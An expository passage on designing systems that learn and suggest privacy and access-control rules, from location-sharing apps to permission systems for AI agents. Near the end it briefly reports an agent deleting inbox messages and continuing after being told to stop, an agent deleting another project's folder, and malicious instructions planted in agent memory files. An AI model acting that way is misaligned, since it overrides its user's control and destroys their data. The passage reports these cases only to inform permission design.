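Suppose the app has handled 100 requests. Eric wanted to grant 60 of them and refuse 40, but the app wrongly refused ten and wrongly granted ten, so its accuracy is 80%. Eric hears about the ten wrong refusals and audits only those. A single rule that shows his location to everyone at all times is now among the best-scoring of all possible policies, because it is very simple and makes no errors on the audited requests. Its accuracy on all 100 requests is only 60%. Only the penalty for deviation, or the cap on the number of edits, keeps the program from suggesting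 it immediately.

The complexity term makes this worse, because removing a restriction makes a rule simpler as well as broader. Policy miners have had the same problem. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes a method by Xu and Stoller that repeatedly picks the rule covering the most permitted requests not yet covered, a criterion that on its own favors broad rules. Another miner, Rhapsody, first collects rules that cover enough of the log and then filters out the overly permissive ones, according to *Machine Learning in Access Control*. A system that suggests changes to a privacy policy could use a similar filter. A few audits of correct refusals could also improve its suggestions a lot. If Eric had confirmed ten correct refusals, the open-to-all rule would have had ten errors.

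Selective auditing also distorts any estimate of how good the policy is. Eric audited ten decisions and all ten were wrong, but the app was right four times out of five. Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that would confirm a diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work showing that developers who evaluate a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misjudge how it will perform on everyone else. A progress bar in Eric's app showing "accuracy on your audits" would have the same fault.

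The general name for this problem in machine learning is selective labels. The usual example, used in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. If a defendant is jailed before trial, no one can observe whether he would have returned to court, so the decision to jail him hides the outcome that a risk model is meant to predict. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often can't deal with this effectively, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions.

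Eric's app is in a better position than the court because Eric can judge a refusal as easily as a disclosure. The right answer is whatever he wanted, and he usually knows what that was. Audits are missing because he didn't look, so the app could get them by asking him. The firewall administrator's position is closer to the judge's, since she can see that the firewall rejected a packet, but often not whether the packet would have done any harm. Even in Eric's app, an earlier decision can affect the data indirectly. If the app refuses Steve often enough, he may stop asking, and the log then contains nothing new about him.

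The program can fill the gaps by guessing. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues let it weight its inferences about unaudited decisions by how recent each decision was and by whether the inferred feedback is positive or negative. It can also interpolate between audits. If Eric wanted to be visible to Bob at 17:10 and again at 17:40, the program can assume that he wouldn't have minded at 17:25. Cranshaw and colleagues expect only a small share of observations to be audited, and chose a model they could extend to learn from unaudited ones too, although they didn't test that extension. Such guesses are reasonable between two audits that agree, but much weaker for times after the last audit, such as Friday evening.

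The app can also choose what to ask. Cranshaw and colleagues mention that Fang and LeFevre used active learning to find sharing policies for Facebook. In active learning, the program picks which examples a person labels. With Eric's rule, a program about to suggest change A could first ask him whether co-workers should see him at half past five on a Friday. His answer would settle whether to suggest the change, but the question would interrupt him once more. Asking about a few randomly chosen decisions each week would interrupt him more often, but it would also reveal wrong disclosures that nobody had complained about.

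Even with these measures, the program will sometimes suggest edits that cover hours or people it has no audits for. It can identify these edits, because it can list the requests each one would newly allow and check which resemble anything in the log. The suggestion to Eric could read "extend to six o'clock, Monday to Friday; no requests so far on Fridays after five". He could then accept the change for Monday to Thursday and leave Friday unchanged.

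## Keeping each change small, and what that costs

A person can check one changed rule more easily than ten, but a learner limited to one change at a time could end up with a worse policy than a learner that can start again. Cranshaw and colleagues measured this loss on Locaccino policies. They let one learner rebuild the whole policy whenever new data arrived. Four restricted learners got the same data but could take only one small step towards the rebuilt policy each time.

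### Turning bell curves into boxes

Their learners don't search over rules directly. They describe the situations in which a user wants a friend to see her as a Gaussian mixture. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution, dense at its centre and thinner further out. Here it has the same three dimensions as Locaccino's boxes, so it looks like a cloud with a centre and a width in each dimension. A mixture adds several such clouds, or components, together:

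p(x | allow) = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> · N(x; μ<sub>k</sub>, Σ<sub>k</sub>)

N is the Gaussian density at the point x, μ<sub>k</sub> is the centre of component k, Σ<sub>k</sub> holds its variances (the squares of its widths), and π<sub>k</sub> is its weight, the share of points that belong to it. A second mixture describes the situations the user wants to keep private. For a new request, the learner calculates the density under each mixture, multiplies it by how often the corresponding answer occurs, and picks the more probable answer.

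The user doesn't have to read any of this, because each component converts into a box. The box extends c standard deviations from the centre in both directions along each dimension. With c = 2, a component centred on 13:00 with a standard deviation of two hours becomes a rule from 9:00 to 17:00. (The paper's formula multiplies c by the variance instead, but that would be in squared hours.) A component that is far more spread out in time than on the map becomes a rule about a place that applies at almost any hour.

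Locaccino refuses requests by default, so the learner subtracts the "deny" boxes from the "allow" boxes and suggests what remains. A small change to the mixture can therefore change the rules a lot. If a new "deny" box falls in the middle of an "allow" box, describing the remainder takes six boxes, one for each face of the hole.

### One step towards a better fit

In each round, the learner first fits a new mixture to all the labelled data so far, ignoring the current policy. It uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating which component produced each point and refitting the components to their points. It chooses the number of components using BIC, a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

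The learner then measures how far each current component is from each new one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over points drawn from p, so it is large when q describes p's data badly. The two directions can give different values, and the symmetrised version used here adds them. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation, the sum is the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations.

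Suppose Eric's current mixture has an office component centred on 13:00 with a width of two hours, and a gym component centred on 19:00 with a width of one hour. In the fresh fit, both centres are an hour later and the widths are the same. For time alone, the divergence is (1/2)² = 0.25 between the two office components and 1 between the two gym components. It would be 31.75 between the old office and the new gym, and 16.75 between the old gym and the new office. The Hungarian method, an algorithm that finds the pairing with the lowest total divergence without trying every pairing, matches office with office and gym with gym, for a total of 1.25.

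The learner can now do one of three things:

- add a component from the fresh fit, which roughly means adding a rule;
- delete a current component, which roughly means deleting a rule;
- swap a current component for its partner in the fresh fit, which roughly means modifying a rule.

The simplest of the four restricted learners adds a component if the fresh fit has more of them than the current mixture and deletes one if it has fewer. Otherwise, it finds the pair of old and new components that are furthest apart and replaces the old one with the new. It keeps the change only if it raises the likelihood, which is the probability the mixture gives the labelled data. For Eric, the gym pair is furthest apart, so his gym rule moves from 17:00–21:00 to 18:00–22:00 and his office rule can't change until a later round. Cranshaw and colleagues allow one operation per round, but their algorithms treat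 the "allow" and "deny" mixtures separately, so a round could bring one change to each.

A swap replaces a box's centre and width in all three dimensions, so a single swap could move the box across town and from morning to evening. The restriction limits how many components change but not how far they move, although the matching makes such large moves less likely.

### Two points of accuracy

The test covered the 88 policies of 11 users whom Locaccino had tracked for at least three weeks. The learners received 75 new labelled observations in each of 30 rounds. Cranshaw and colleagues always tested them on later observations from the user's history, so a learner lost accuracy whenever the user's routine changed, as it would in real use.

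| Learner | How it chooses the change | Accuracy after 30 rounds | Mean change per round (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Replaces the whole mixture | 0.87 | 2.15 |
| Restricted | At random, favouring distant components with large weights | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Restricted | Most distant, taking weight into account | between 0.76 and 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Restricted | At random, favouring distant components | between 0.76 and 0.85 | 0.66 |
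| Restricted | Most distant | 0.76 | 1.49 |

The best restricted learner made two more mistakes per hundred decisions than the unrestricted one, but its changes were less than half as large on average. All the restricted learners except the last were converging on the unrestricted learner's accuracy. The average change sizes exclude rounds in which nothing changed. Restricted learners probably had more of these rounds, because the likelihood test can reject their one step, so the real difference in how much the policies changed is likely larger than the table shows.

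The least accurate of the four restricted learners also made the largest changes, so small steps can't explain its poor result. Cranshaw and colleagues don't give a reason, but the learner may have got stuck. When the fresh fit has fewer components than the current mixture, it tries only to delete a component, which rarely raises the likelihood. Because it is deterministic, it may propose the same failing deletion round after round. The other three all involve some randomness and would eventually try something else.

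The effect of a two-point loss on real users is harder to judge. The labels came from rules that the users had already written, so the right answers were always consistent and a set of boxes could always express them. A policy can also match a user's written rules without matching what the user wants, as the first policies of PeopleFinder's users showed. Producing the labels also took no effort from users. Thirty rounds of 75 labels come to 2,250 for each friend, and someone who received five requests a day and audited them all would need 450 days to provide that many.

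The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It describes 2,000 observations per user, with the first 60% used for training. That gives 1,200 observations, enough for 16 rounds. If the data did run out, the restricted learners spent the remaining rounds catching up with a target that had stopped changing, which is easier than keeping up with a user whose data keep arriving.

No one reviewed the suggestions in this experiment, so only the user study that Cranshaw and colleagues left for later could show whether smaller steps are easier to review. KL divergence measures how far a distribution moved, which may not match how large the change seems to a reader. For example, Eric's two rules each moved by an hour, but one change scored four times as high as the other.

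Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, tested different size limits. Their system improves a "skill", a document of instructions that an AI agent reads before a task, and a cap limits the number of edits in each step. With a cap of one edit, the agent scored 85.5% on a question-answering test, 77.5% on spreadsheet tasks and 62.1% on mathematics. With a cap of 16, it scored 86.8%, 78.2% and 65.3%, and with no cap it scored 84.6%, 75.7% and 57.3%.

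The results are too noisy to show that a moderate cap is better than none. A cap of four scored 56.5% on mathematics in one comparison and 61.3% in another. The figures do support the conclusion that even a cap of one edit did little harm to scores on these tests. An automatic check accepted or rejected the edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have understood them.

### When the next step makes things worse

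Small steps can also prevent a learner from reaching a better rule. Suppose Eric moves to the evening shift and wants his co-workers to see his location from 18:00 to 22:00, but his rule still shares it from 9:00 to 17:00. In this simplified example, the program can move one end of the window by one hour at a time, and its score counts only errors. Eric has audited one request in each hour from 9:00 to 22:00, 13 in all. The old rule gets 12 of them wrong, eight by disclosing his location during the day and four by refusing in the evening.

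Each hour the program trims from the start of the window removes one error. After eight accepted suggestions, the window is empty and four errors remain. To remove any more errors, the program has to extend the window over the hour from 17:00 to 18:00, when Eric wants privacy.

| Window | Errors in 13 audits |
|---|---|
| 9:00–17:00 (the old rule) | 12 |
| 17:00–17:00 (empty) | 4 |
| 17:00–18:00 | 5 |
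| 17:00–19:00 | 4 |
| 18:00–19:00 | 3 |
| 18:00–22:00 (what Eric wants) | 0 |

A program that accepts only improvements stops at four errors, with an app that refuses everyone. This policy is a local optimum, meaning that it scores better than all its neighbours although a better policy exists further away. Every route from the old window to the new one in one-hour moves must pass through that hour, so trimming first was not the mistake. Even if nobody had asked for Eric's location between 17:00 and 18:00, a program that requires strict improvement, as Yang and colleagues' does, would still stop, because the extension would leave the score unchanged.

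Even if the program could take the bad step, the two windows are 14 changes apart, so at one change every other day Eric would wait four weeks for something he could type in a few seconds.

One remedy is to let the program combine several edits in one suggestion. From the empty window, three moves together produce 18:00–19:00, which has three errors and passes the test. The program can only sample such combinations, so it may miss the right one. Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues also list search methods that can get past a step that makes the policy worse. Simulated annealing sometimes moves to a worse policy, but less often as the search goes on. Tabu search moves to the best neighbour even if it is worse than the current policy, and keeps a list of recent moves to avoid immediately undoing them.

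Both methods can work on a draft while the app keeps enforcing the old rule, so Eric never has to live under the intermediate policies, but he then has to judge a larger change. Showing him the steps wouldn't help much, since some of them were bad policies themselves.

Larger changes aren't always harder to read, however. "Change 9:00–17:00 to 18:00–22:00" fits on one line, even though it amounts to 14 one-hour moves. A designer can remove this local optimum by making "move the whole window" a single edit, which is almost as easy to read as a small one. The swap in the Gaussian method does much the same. But the designer has to anticipate which large moves people will need, and each kind adds more candidates to the search.

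*SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that useful changes often look bad at first. The system also rewrites skills for AI agents, but it keeps drafts separate from the version in use and can keep editing a draft that scores below that version. Over 86 tasks, a small model's average score rose from 49.1% to 66.4%. On a task about detecting gravitational waves, one draft passed eight of nine checks in every run and still scored zero. The next edit put an existing setting next to the steps that needed it, and the new version passed every check.

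The final skill improved the score on 29 tasks. On 16 of them, it was developed from a draft that had scored below the version in use at the time. A search that accepted only improvements might still have succeeded on those 16 by another route. Ma and colleagues developed and tested the skills on the same tasks, so the gains could be smaller on new ones. No person had to approve the finished versions. In an approval loop, the person would see the result of several rounds of drafting as one suggestion.

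### Small approvals that add up

Limiting the size of each change does not limit their total effect. Suppose Eric starts with his original rule and, over about two weeks, accepts eight suggestions that each extend the end of the window by one hour. Each suggestion responds to a genuine complaint, such as the app refusing Bob at 17:20 on a Monday or Ann at 18:10 on a Wednesday. The rule now runs from 9:00 to 1:00 the next morning. Eric wanted to correct eight refusals, but he has doubled the time that all his co-workers can see him, from 40 hours a week to 80.

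The deviation term in the patent's score doesn't prevent this, because Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues measure deviation from the policy in force. Once Eric accepts an extension, the extended rule becomes the policy in force and the count starts again from zero. If each of T changes has a deviation of at most δ, the most that a designer can promise about the total is

Δ(P<sub>T</sub>, P<sub>0</sub>) ≤ T · δ

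and this grows for as long as Eric keeps accepting. It also holds only for measures that behave like ordinary distances, such as the number of edits. With symmetrised KL divergence, the total can be larger than the sum of the steps. If eight swaps each moved Eric's office component one hour later, each would score 0.25, and together they would add up to 2. But the last component would be eight hours, or four widths, from the first, and the divergence between them would be 16.

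The restricted learners in the Locaccino test were heading for the same policy as the unrestricted one. In each round, they took a step towards a mixture that the program had fitted without regard to the current policy. Thirty rounds were enough to replace most components, perhaps more than once. A user who accepted every suggestion without much thought would end up with nearly the policy that a black box would have given her at once.

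A long series of changes may be what the user wants. When Eric moves to the evening shift, the right policy is very different from the old one. Drift is a problem when he would have rejected the total change if he had seen it all at once, and the app can find out only by showing it to him.

The app could therefore store the last version Eric reviewed in full and compare each suggestion with both that version and the current one. The third extension might read: "Extend to 20:00. When you last reviewed this rule, it ended at 17:00." This adds one sentence to read. A stricter design would also limit how far the policy can move from the reviewed version and ask for a full review at that limit. With a limit of four edits and one change every other day, Eric would have to review the policy about every eight days. If he had a separate policy for each of eight friends, rereading them all that often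 would bring back much of the work the suggestions were supposed to save.

The stored version should change only after a full review. If every accepted suggestion updated it, the comparison would again show Eric only the changes from the latest hour.

Both skill-editing systems include automatic checks against older versions. Yang and colleagues run the current version and the one from the previous pass over the training data on the same tasks. They sort the results into improvements, regressions, persistent failures and stable successes, and use them to write longer-term guidance into the skill. Removing this step from a system that already lacked a related memory of past edits lowered the spreadsheet score from 75.7% to 55.0%, while the scores on the other two tests rose slightly. Because the older version is only one pass behind, this comparison would also miss a slow drift over many passes.

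Ma and colleagues have a stricter setting, in which a new version must beat both the version in use and the original on average score. This stops the system from gradually losing what the original could do, but the score doesn't measure whether the skill still resembles anything a person has read. Eric's eight extensions would easily pass a similar test, since each one corrected an error in his log.

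Staying close to an older version can also reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes how, when developers update a model that people are already using, the new model loses more accuracy the more they force it to be compatible with the old one. Adjusting the training objective to individual users improved this trade-off by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. A single cap on total deviation would probably also suit some users much better than others, and it would hold back those whose lives had changed the most. That is a reason for the cap to trigger a review instead of blocking further changes.

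## Rules suggested by language models and AI agents

A location app that uses neighbourhood search can suggest only the kinds of edit its designer listed in advance, but a language model doesn't need such a list. Suppose Eric complains that Bob couldn't see his location when Eric was late for their meeting. The model can use that one correction to draft a rule that no set of Locaccino's boxes could express: "When Eric is late for a meeting, show the other people invited where he is until he arrives."

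But a fixed list also lets the designer work out in advance what a single suggestion could do. A model writing free text could just as easily draft "Let colleagues see Eric whenever they have a work reason". That rule would also have let Bob in, and its effect depends on what counts as a work reason. Counting edits gives little protection with free text, because replacing "colleagues" with "contacts" changes one word and could expose Eric to hundreds of people. The program also can't replay a free-text rule against the log unless a model interprets it, which introduces the kind of errors that Yan measured.

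A designer can let a language model draft permissions while limiting what they can contain. In *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for AI agents, a user can type a request to give the agent access to her calendar for July. A language model turns the request into a formal permission, using only the types of resource and action that the calendar application has defined. The user reviews the permission and can change it before the system adds it. The model might get the month wrong, but it can't create a permission that the calendar doesn't support. The system can also infer permissions from a task description or the agent's plan. Review matters more in that case because the user didn't explicitly request the permission.

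### A clarification that becomes a policy

*DoubleAgents* turns a user's answer into a lasting rule without this review. Its main example is Lee, a PhD student who has to fill four seminar slots with four speakers. Lee starts with a panel of six general rules written by the researchers, such as to stop contacting someone after three unanswered emails. At each step, the agent summarises its progress, highlights the rules in the panel that seem relevant and proposes a plan. Lee approves the plan, then the individual actions, then the text of each email.

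One speaker, Lucy Tran, asks to give her talk over Zoom. A detector, a language model that compares incoming messages with the existing rules, finds no rule that covers remote talks. The agent asks Lee what to do, and he types "Zoom is allowed." The agent drafts a reply to Tran, and Lee reviews and sends it. The system also adds a rule that allows Zoom when speakers ask for it, so the agent won't need to ask Lee if another speaker makes the same request.

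Lee approved the reply but never approves the rule in this example, although he can later edit or delete it in the panel. He may have meant to make an exception for Tran because she is a busy professor, but the rule makes the same exception for a student who works down the corridor. In another version of the example, the user prefers Tran to come in person because the audience may be large, and the system records that remote participation is not preferred. If the rule leaves out the reason, as this description suggests, it will also discourage Zoom for a talk with ten attendees. The agent could have asked "For every speaker, or only for Prof. Tran?", which Lee could have answered in a few seconds.

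Even a correctly worded rule may have no effect, because a language model decides which rules apply at each step. The researchers tested this on 30 situations from their user study by comparing the model's choices with the rules that participants had approved. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the model picks most of the right rules and few wrong ones. The best method scored 0.70 out of 1, and the other three scored 0.27 or less. Lee can catch an omitted rule by reading the plan, but only if he keeps reading every plan. The detector for new kinds of cases classified 93% of 100 test messages correctly when it was given the existing rules. When it misses a new kind of case, the agent doesn't ask Lee, so nothing prompts him to write a rule.

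The system's second way of learning is from the user's edits, without writing rules. When Lee edits a plan, an action or an email, a language model describes the edit in a short note, which the agent consults in later steps. The model is instructed to record what changed and not to guess why. In the example, Lee corrects the date format in an email to one speaker and adds that his advisor recommended that speaker. The next draft, to Tran, uses the corrected date format. It should not repeat the line about the advisor, which might be false for Tran. The drafting model has to work out which edits apply to which people, with little more instruction than to be smart about it. If it guesses wrong, Lee can see and correct the mistake in the draft, but he has no general statement to accept or reject.

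Ten people used the system on two consecutive days. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of how well its policies and templates matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12, and their reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75. They became more comfortable letting it draft and send most kinds of email, but not emails asking for clarification. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The ratings also don't measure whether the rules were accurate. Two organisers then used the system for three real events and kept the right to approve every action.

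Other designers could copy the rehearsal feature. Before any real email goes out, Lee can run the agent against simulated speakers, with a day passing in a minute or two. This lets him find out how broad a rule is before it affects anyone, including in cases that a log of past decisions wouldn't contain. It works only if the simulated speakers make the requests that real ones would. One organiser still had to adjust the policies and run new simulations after real events turned out to be more complicated.

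### Instructions that rebuild the whole policy

A model can also rewrite the whole policy each time the person adds something. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, had people with little technical background teach an AI agent to drive in a racing game. A person might type "Slow down in front of a bend" and then drive a lap as a demonstration. The language model turns the instructions into a structure, a small network of named quantities such as "target speed" with links showing which ones affect which. Training on the demonstrations then sets the strength of each link:

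structure = LLM(all instructions so far)

weights = argmin<sub>Θ</sub> Σ<sub>(s,a)∈D</sub> ‖a − π<sub>Θ</sub>(s)‖

D is the set of demonstrations, s is a situation on the track, a is what the person did there, and π<sub>Θ</sub>(s) is what the policy would do with weights Θ. Training picks the weights that bring the policy's actions closest to the person's.

The system then shows the person a summary in English and lets them watch the agent drive. If the agent slows down too much in corners, or the summary doesn't mention driving onto the grass, they can add or remove an instruction or demonstration and start again.

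For each new structure, the model receives the complete list of instructions but not the previous structure, so adding one sentence about grass could change how the agent takes corners. The model writes the summary while designing the structure, before training sets the weights. The summary can therefore list "corner ahead" as an influence on speed, but it can't show how strong that influence became. Watching the agent drive is a better check, at least for the kinds of track the person watches.

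In a study of 34 people, each participant taught either this system or a generic imitation-learning baseline and decided when to stop. Zhu and colleagues report that their system produced more robust policies and was no less usable. The result suggests that people without a technical background can improve a policy by combining instructions with demonstrations. It doesn't isolate the benefit of reviewing the policy, because the two methods also differed in the structure of the policy and in whether people could give instructions. Participants also reviewed each new version after the system had built it. Reviewing afterwards is fine in a racing game, where a bad policy loses a lap, but riskier when an agent is sending real emails.

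### A readable policy that nobody approves

*SAGER* (Tao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives each user of a recommendation system a document that describes, in ordinary words, her main preferences, her habits and the criteria she seems to use when choosing. After each choice, a language model compares the item she picked with the ones she didn't and proposes changes to the document. The system merges these changes automatically, without giving her a chance to read or approve them. She could understand the document if she saw it, but she doesn't share control of it in the sense used for location rules.

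The method still gives a single choice limited weight. Each preference has a low, medium or high confidence level. If the user picks an Italian restaurant for the first time, "Italian food" can enter the document at low confidence, and a second such choice can raise it to medium. A choice that clearly contradicts a preference lowers it by one level. The system doesn't treat an unchosen restaurant as disliked, since the user may not have noticed it.

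Before a recommendation, another model condenses the document to about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), using only preferences with at least medium confidence. Tao and colleagues chose this length because, in their tests with one model, adding more than about 100 tokens made recommendations worse. So even a user who had read and approved the full document wouldn't know exactly which parts influenced a recommendation.

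The system achieved state-of-the-art results on four public benchmarks. Automatic updates may be good enough for restaurant recommendations, since users can easily ignore a poor one. But if the same method learned whom an agent may email, a wrong guess could lead the agent to send a confidential file before the user could correct what the method had learned.

### What one approval can support

Suppose Eric's AI agent asks to email the March invoices to his accountant, Dana, and he approves. The agent could offer to remember this decision as a narrow, a medium or a broad rule. In this invented example, its next 40 actions are all emails:

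- six send Dana invoices, and Eric would approve them all;
- six send Dana something else, and he would refuse one, which attaches a client's confidential contract;
- 28 go to other people, and he would refuse seven.

| Rule | Emails it settles | Settled wrongly | Left for Eric to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: allow emails to Dana that attach invoices | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Medium: allow any email to Dana | 12 | 1 | 28 |
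| Broad: allow any email | 40 | 8 | 0 |

A rule that covered only the March invoices would be narrower still, and would probably settle none of the 40.

The best rule depends on how bad an unwanted email is. If one unwanted email is as bad for Eric as answering k prompts, the narrow rule is as bad as answering 34 prompts, the medium rule 28 + k, and the broad rule 8k. The broad rule is best when k is below 4, the medium rule when k is between 4 and 6, and the narrow rule when k is above 6. Sending a client's contract to the wrong person is surely worse than answering six prompts, so Eric should prefer the narrow rule. This assumes he answers each prompt correctly, but people often approve things they didn't want.

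One approval from Eric isn't enough to identify the right rule. A rule can include or ignore the email's recipient, attachment type, subject and time of sending, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible rules. All of them fit the one email he approved. As with Eric's location rules, a penalty for complexity would favour the rule with no conditions, which allows every email.

More approvals help less than one might expect, because only a refusal can count against a rule that is too broad. In the example, Eric would refuse one email in five, but if the agent asked him about ten of the 40 emails at random, there would still be about an 8% chance that he approved them all. In practice, the first ten might all go to Dana, and they would then give the agent almost no information about emails to other people.

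A language model can still make a reasonable guess, because it has background knowledge that people send invoices to accountants. But that knowledge is about people in general, and Eric may have his own reasons to limit what Dana sees. Yan suggests that systems wait for a pattern and then propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after the user repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the agent could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. With Eric's emails, this could still lead to the medium rule, which would let the client's contract go out without a prompt. To avoid this, the agent would need to notice that all the approved emails contained invoices and limit the rule to emails that do.

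### Letting the user choose how far an approval extends

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for permission systems that involve the user. They compared six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. According to Yan, one of the assistants turns a single permission decision into a broader rule, and the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues found that no design worked best in every context, that user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that designers have to allow for users who tire of prompts. Because the users were simulated, the results can't show which broader rules real people would accept.

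Conleash leaves the choice of breadth to the user. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, designed it to sit between an agent and its tools. It describes every action by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new action only if the new action stays within it on all four:

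φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if l<sub>i</sub> ⊑ l<sub>i</sub>′, l<sub>o</sub> ⊑ l<sub>o</sub>′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′

φ is the new action and φ′ is the approved boundary. The four terms are the source, the destination, the sensitivity and the effects, and ⊑ means "is no broader than". For example, one file is no broader than the folder that contains it, and reading is no broader than reading and writing.

Suppose the agent wants to search a sales folder for prices. The user can let it search either the current file alone or the whole folder. If she chooses the folder, the agent can search it again without asking, but it has to ask before it searches her home directory or deletes anything. If she later widens the approval, the wider approval becomes the new rule.

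Li and colleagues considered choosing how broad a rule should be automatically, by finding the smallest set of rules that reproduces the user's past decisions. This would merge approvals for two files in a folder into one approval for the folder. But the smallest set of rules is often too permissive, for the same reason that a complexity penalty favours "allow every email". Their system instead generates a few options and asks the user to pick one.

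A user could still widen an approval many times, just as Eric's eight one-hour extensions doubled the hours when his co-workers could see him. Conleash partly addresses this by letting the user state a limit in ordinary words, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to people outside the company. A language model turns the limit into a formal rule that later approvals can't override. In a user study, this worked for 45 of the 48 limits people wrote. The failures included vague limits such as "don't touch my photos".

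Conleash performed well in other tests too, but they mainly show that it can enforce its own boundaries. Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions in which developers had used coding agents, with 1,435 tool calls in total. They labelled the calls using Conleash's own definition of a boundary and found 291 that crossed one. Conleash caught 278 of these, and an "always allow" setting caught none. The automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a model to judge each call, and it caught six. In one session, it allowed an agent working on one project to delete a folder belonging to another. The choice of definition favours Conleash in this comparison. As Li and colleagues point out, automatic mode has a different task, which is to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves.

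When Conleash offered limited versions of "always allow", the 16 participants in the study chose one in 46.3% of their decisions. With an ordinary interface, they chose an unlimited "always allow" in 13.3%. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash. People seem more willing to make a standing rule when they can see its limits, but the study was too short to show whether participants would regret any of these rules. They may also have been more careful than usual, since 13 of the 16 said before the study that they use "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

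Conleash still lacks some limits that people might want. It can't express "allow this for today", and it can limit emails to files in an invoice folder only if the user keeps her invoices in one. It also relies on a language model to work out the four properties of each action. In the tests, the model sometimes labelled similar calls differently, which usually led to unnecessary prompts.

### What coding agents keep after an approval

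Coding agents already turn approvals into rules, though the rules don't always match what the user had in mind. As of May 2026, Li and colleagues describe agents that run in a terminal and add approved commands to a list. An entry such as "Bash(ls:*)" lets the agent run "ls", the command for listing files, with any arguments. The entry covers any folder on the computer but doesn't cover other commands that list files.

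For tools from outside services, Claude Code in its default mode and Cursor, another coding tool, offered a cruder choice between allowing a tool once and allowing it always. Claude Code users could also limit a permission to one project. The permission then applied only while the agent was working on that project, but a search tool allowed this way could still search the rest of the user's computer.

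The settings offer finer control than these prompts. According to Yan, who used the developers' documentation as of August 2026, Claude Code accepts "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for particular tools, commands, file paths, web domains and some inputs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines approval modes and fixed policies with a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach on the computer. A user who writes her own rules can therefore be more precise than one who clicks "always allow". A language model could draft the more precise rule and show it to the user when she approves an action.

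Researchers have also tried to build systems that learn when to ask the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, which learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent asks for input. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes a permission assistant that uses machine learning to predict what a user would decide, which could substantially reduce the number of decisions users have to make. Such a predictor could allow Eric's invoices and stop the client's contract without turning either decision into a rule. But Eric couldn't read its predictions in advance, and he would have no single sentence to correct if a prediction was wrong.

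A rule in any form has to control what the agent can do. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Her instruction was clear, but no program enforced it, and the agent started deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

Preferences that agents save in memory files between sessions can have the same weakness. A note that Eric always wants Dana to receive his invoices could influence later emails much as a standing rule would, but if only the language model reads the note, the agent isn't guaranteed to follow it. Attackers can also exploit memory files. In a study listed on the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* page, Gadgil and colleagues found that malicious instructions planted in these files could affect both the current session and later ones.

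If an agent asked Eric before saving a note, he could reject one that misrepresented him or came from someone else. But asking about every note would give him more prompts to answer. A designer could have the agent ask only about notes that affect what it may do, such as whom it can email. It could save a preference for short replies without asking, as long as Eric can find and delete it later.

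## Accepting, modifying or rejecting a suggestion

A suggested change has no effect in an approval loop until the user answers it. The answer determines whether the policy changes and gives the learning system evidence about what the user wants, but that evidence can be poor even when the answer is clear. If Eric rejects a suggestion to extend his rule to six o'clock, the rule stays the same, but his rejection doesn't show whether he dislikes six o'clock or was in a hurry.

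### The review screens

In the firewall interface that Sadeh-Koniecpol and colleagues drew, the administrator works through four screens. She starts with a list of recent decisions and rates each from 1 to 10. After she saves her ratings, the program displays the reason for its suggestions, that she is often dissatisfied when the firewall rejects packets from a certain subnet on port 80, followed by three possible changes. She clicks on the one that would open port 80 to that subnet, and it reappears as a sentence with text boxes, so she can edit the details before clicking "Accept" or "Reject". When she accepts, the program returns her to the list, where the suggestion is now marked "Accepted" and has an "Undo" button. She can still open and answer the other two suggestions.

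The program's reason for proposing a change doesn't show how far the change goes. For example, the user's low ratings might all concern one machine, while the suggestion would admit every machine in the subnet.

A screen for the location app helps more with this. It shows the hours of an existing rule as a bar, with three proposed times, and the user drags the bar to the one he wants. One version also shows past requests from three friends, with a star for decisions the user judged right and an X for those he judged wrong. Eric could see whether ending at six would correct the refusals he complained about, and whether ending at seven would correct any more. If the bar could also stop between the proposed times, editing a suggestion would take no more effort than accepting it.

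### What each answer teaches

| Answer | Effect on the policy | What the program can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The change applies from the next decision | The change looked better than the present rule |
| Edit, then accept | The edited version applies instead | The edited version looked better than the suggested one and the present rule |
| Reject | None | The person didn't want this change, in this form, at this moment |
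| Undo | The earlier rule returns | The change turned out badly, or the person accepted it by mistake |
| No answer | None | Very little |

Accepting a suggestion is evidence only that the administrator preferred the change to the present rule. She can accept several suggestions from the same list, so her first acceptance doesn't show that she preferred that suggestion to the other two. She also accepts the change before she has used it. An undo after a week of use is better evidence than the original click, though an undo after two seconds probably just means that she clicked by mistake.

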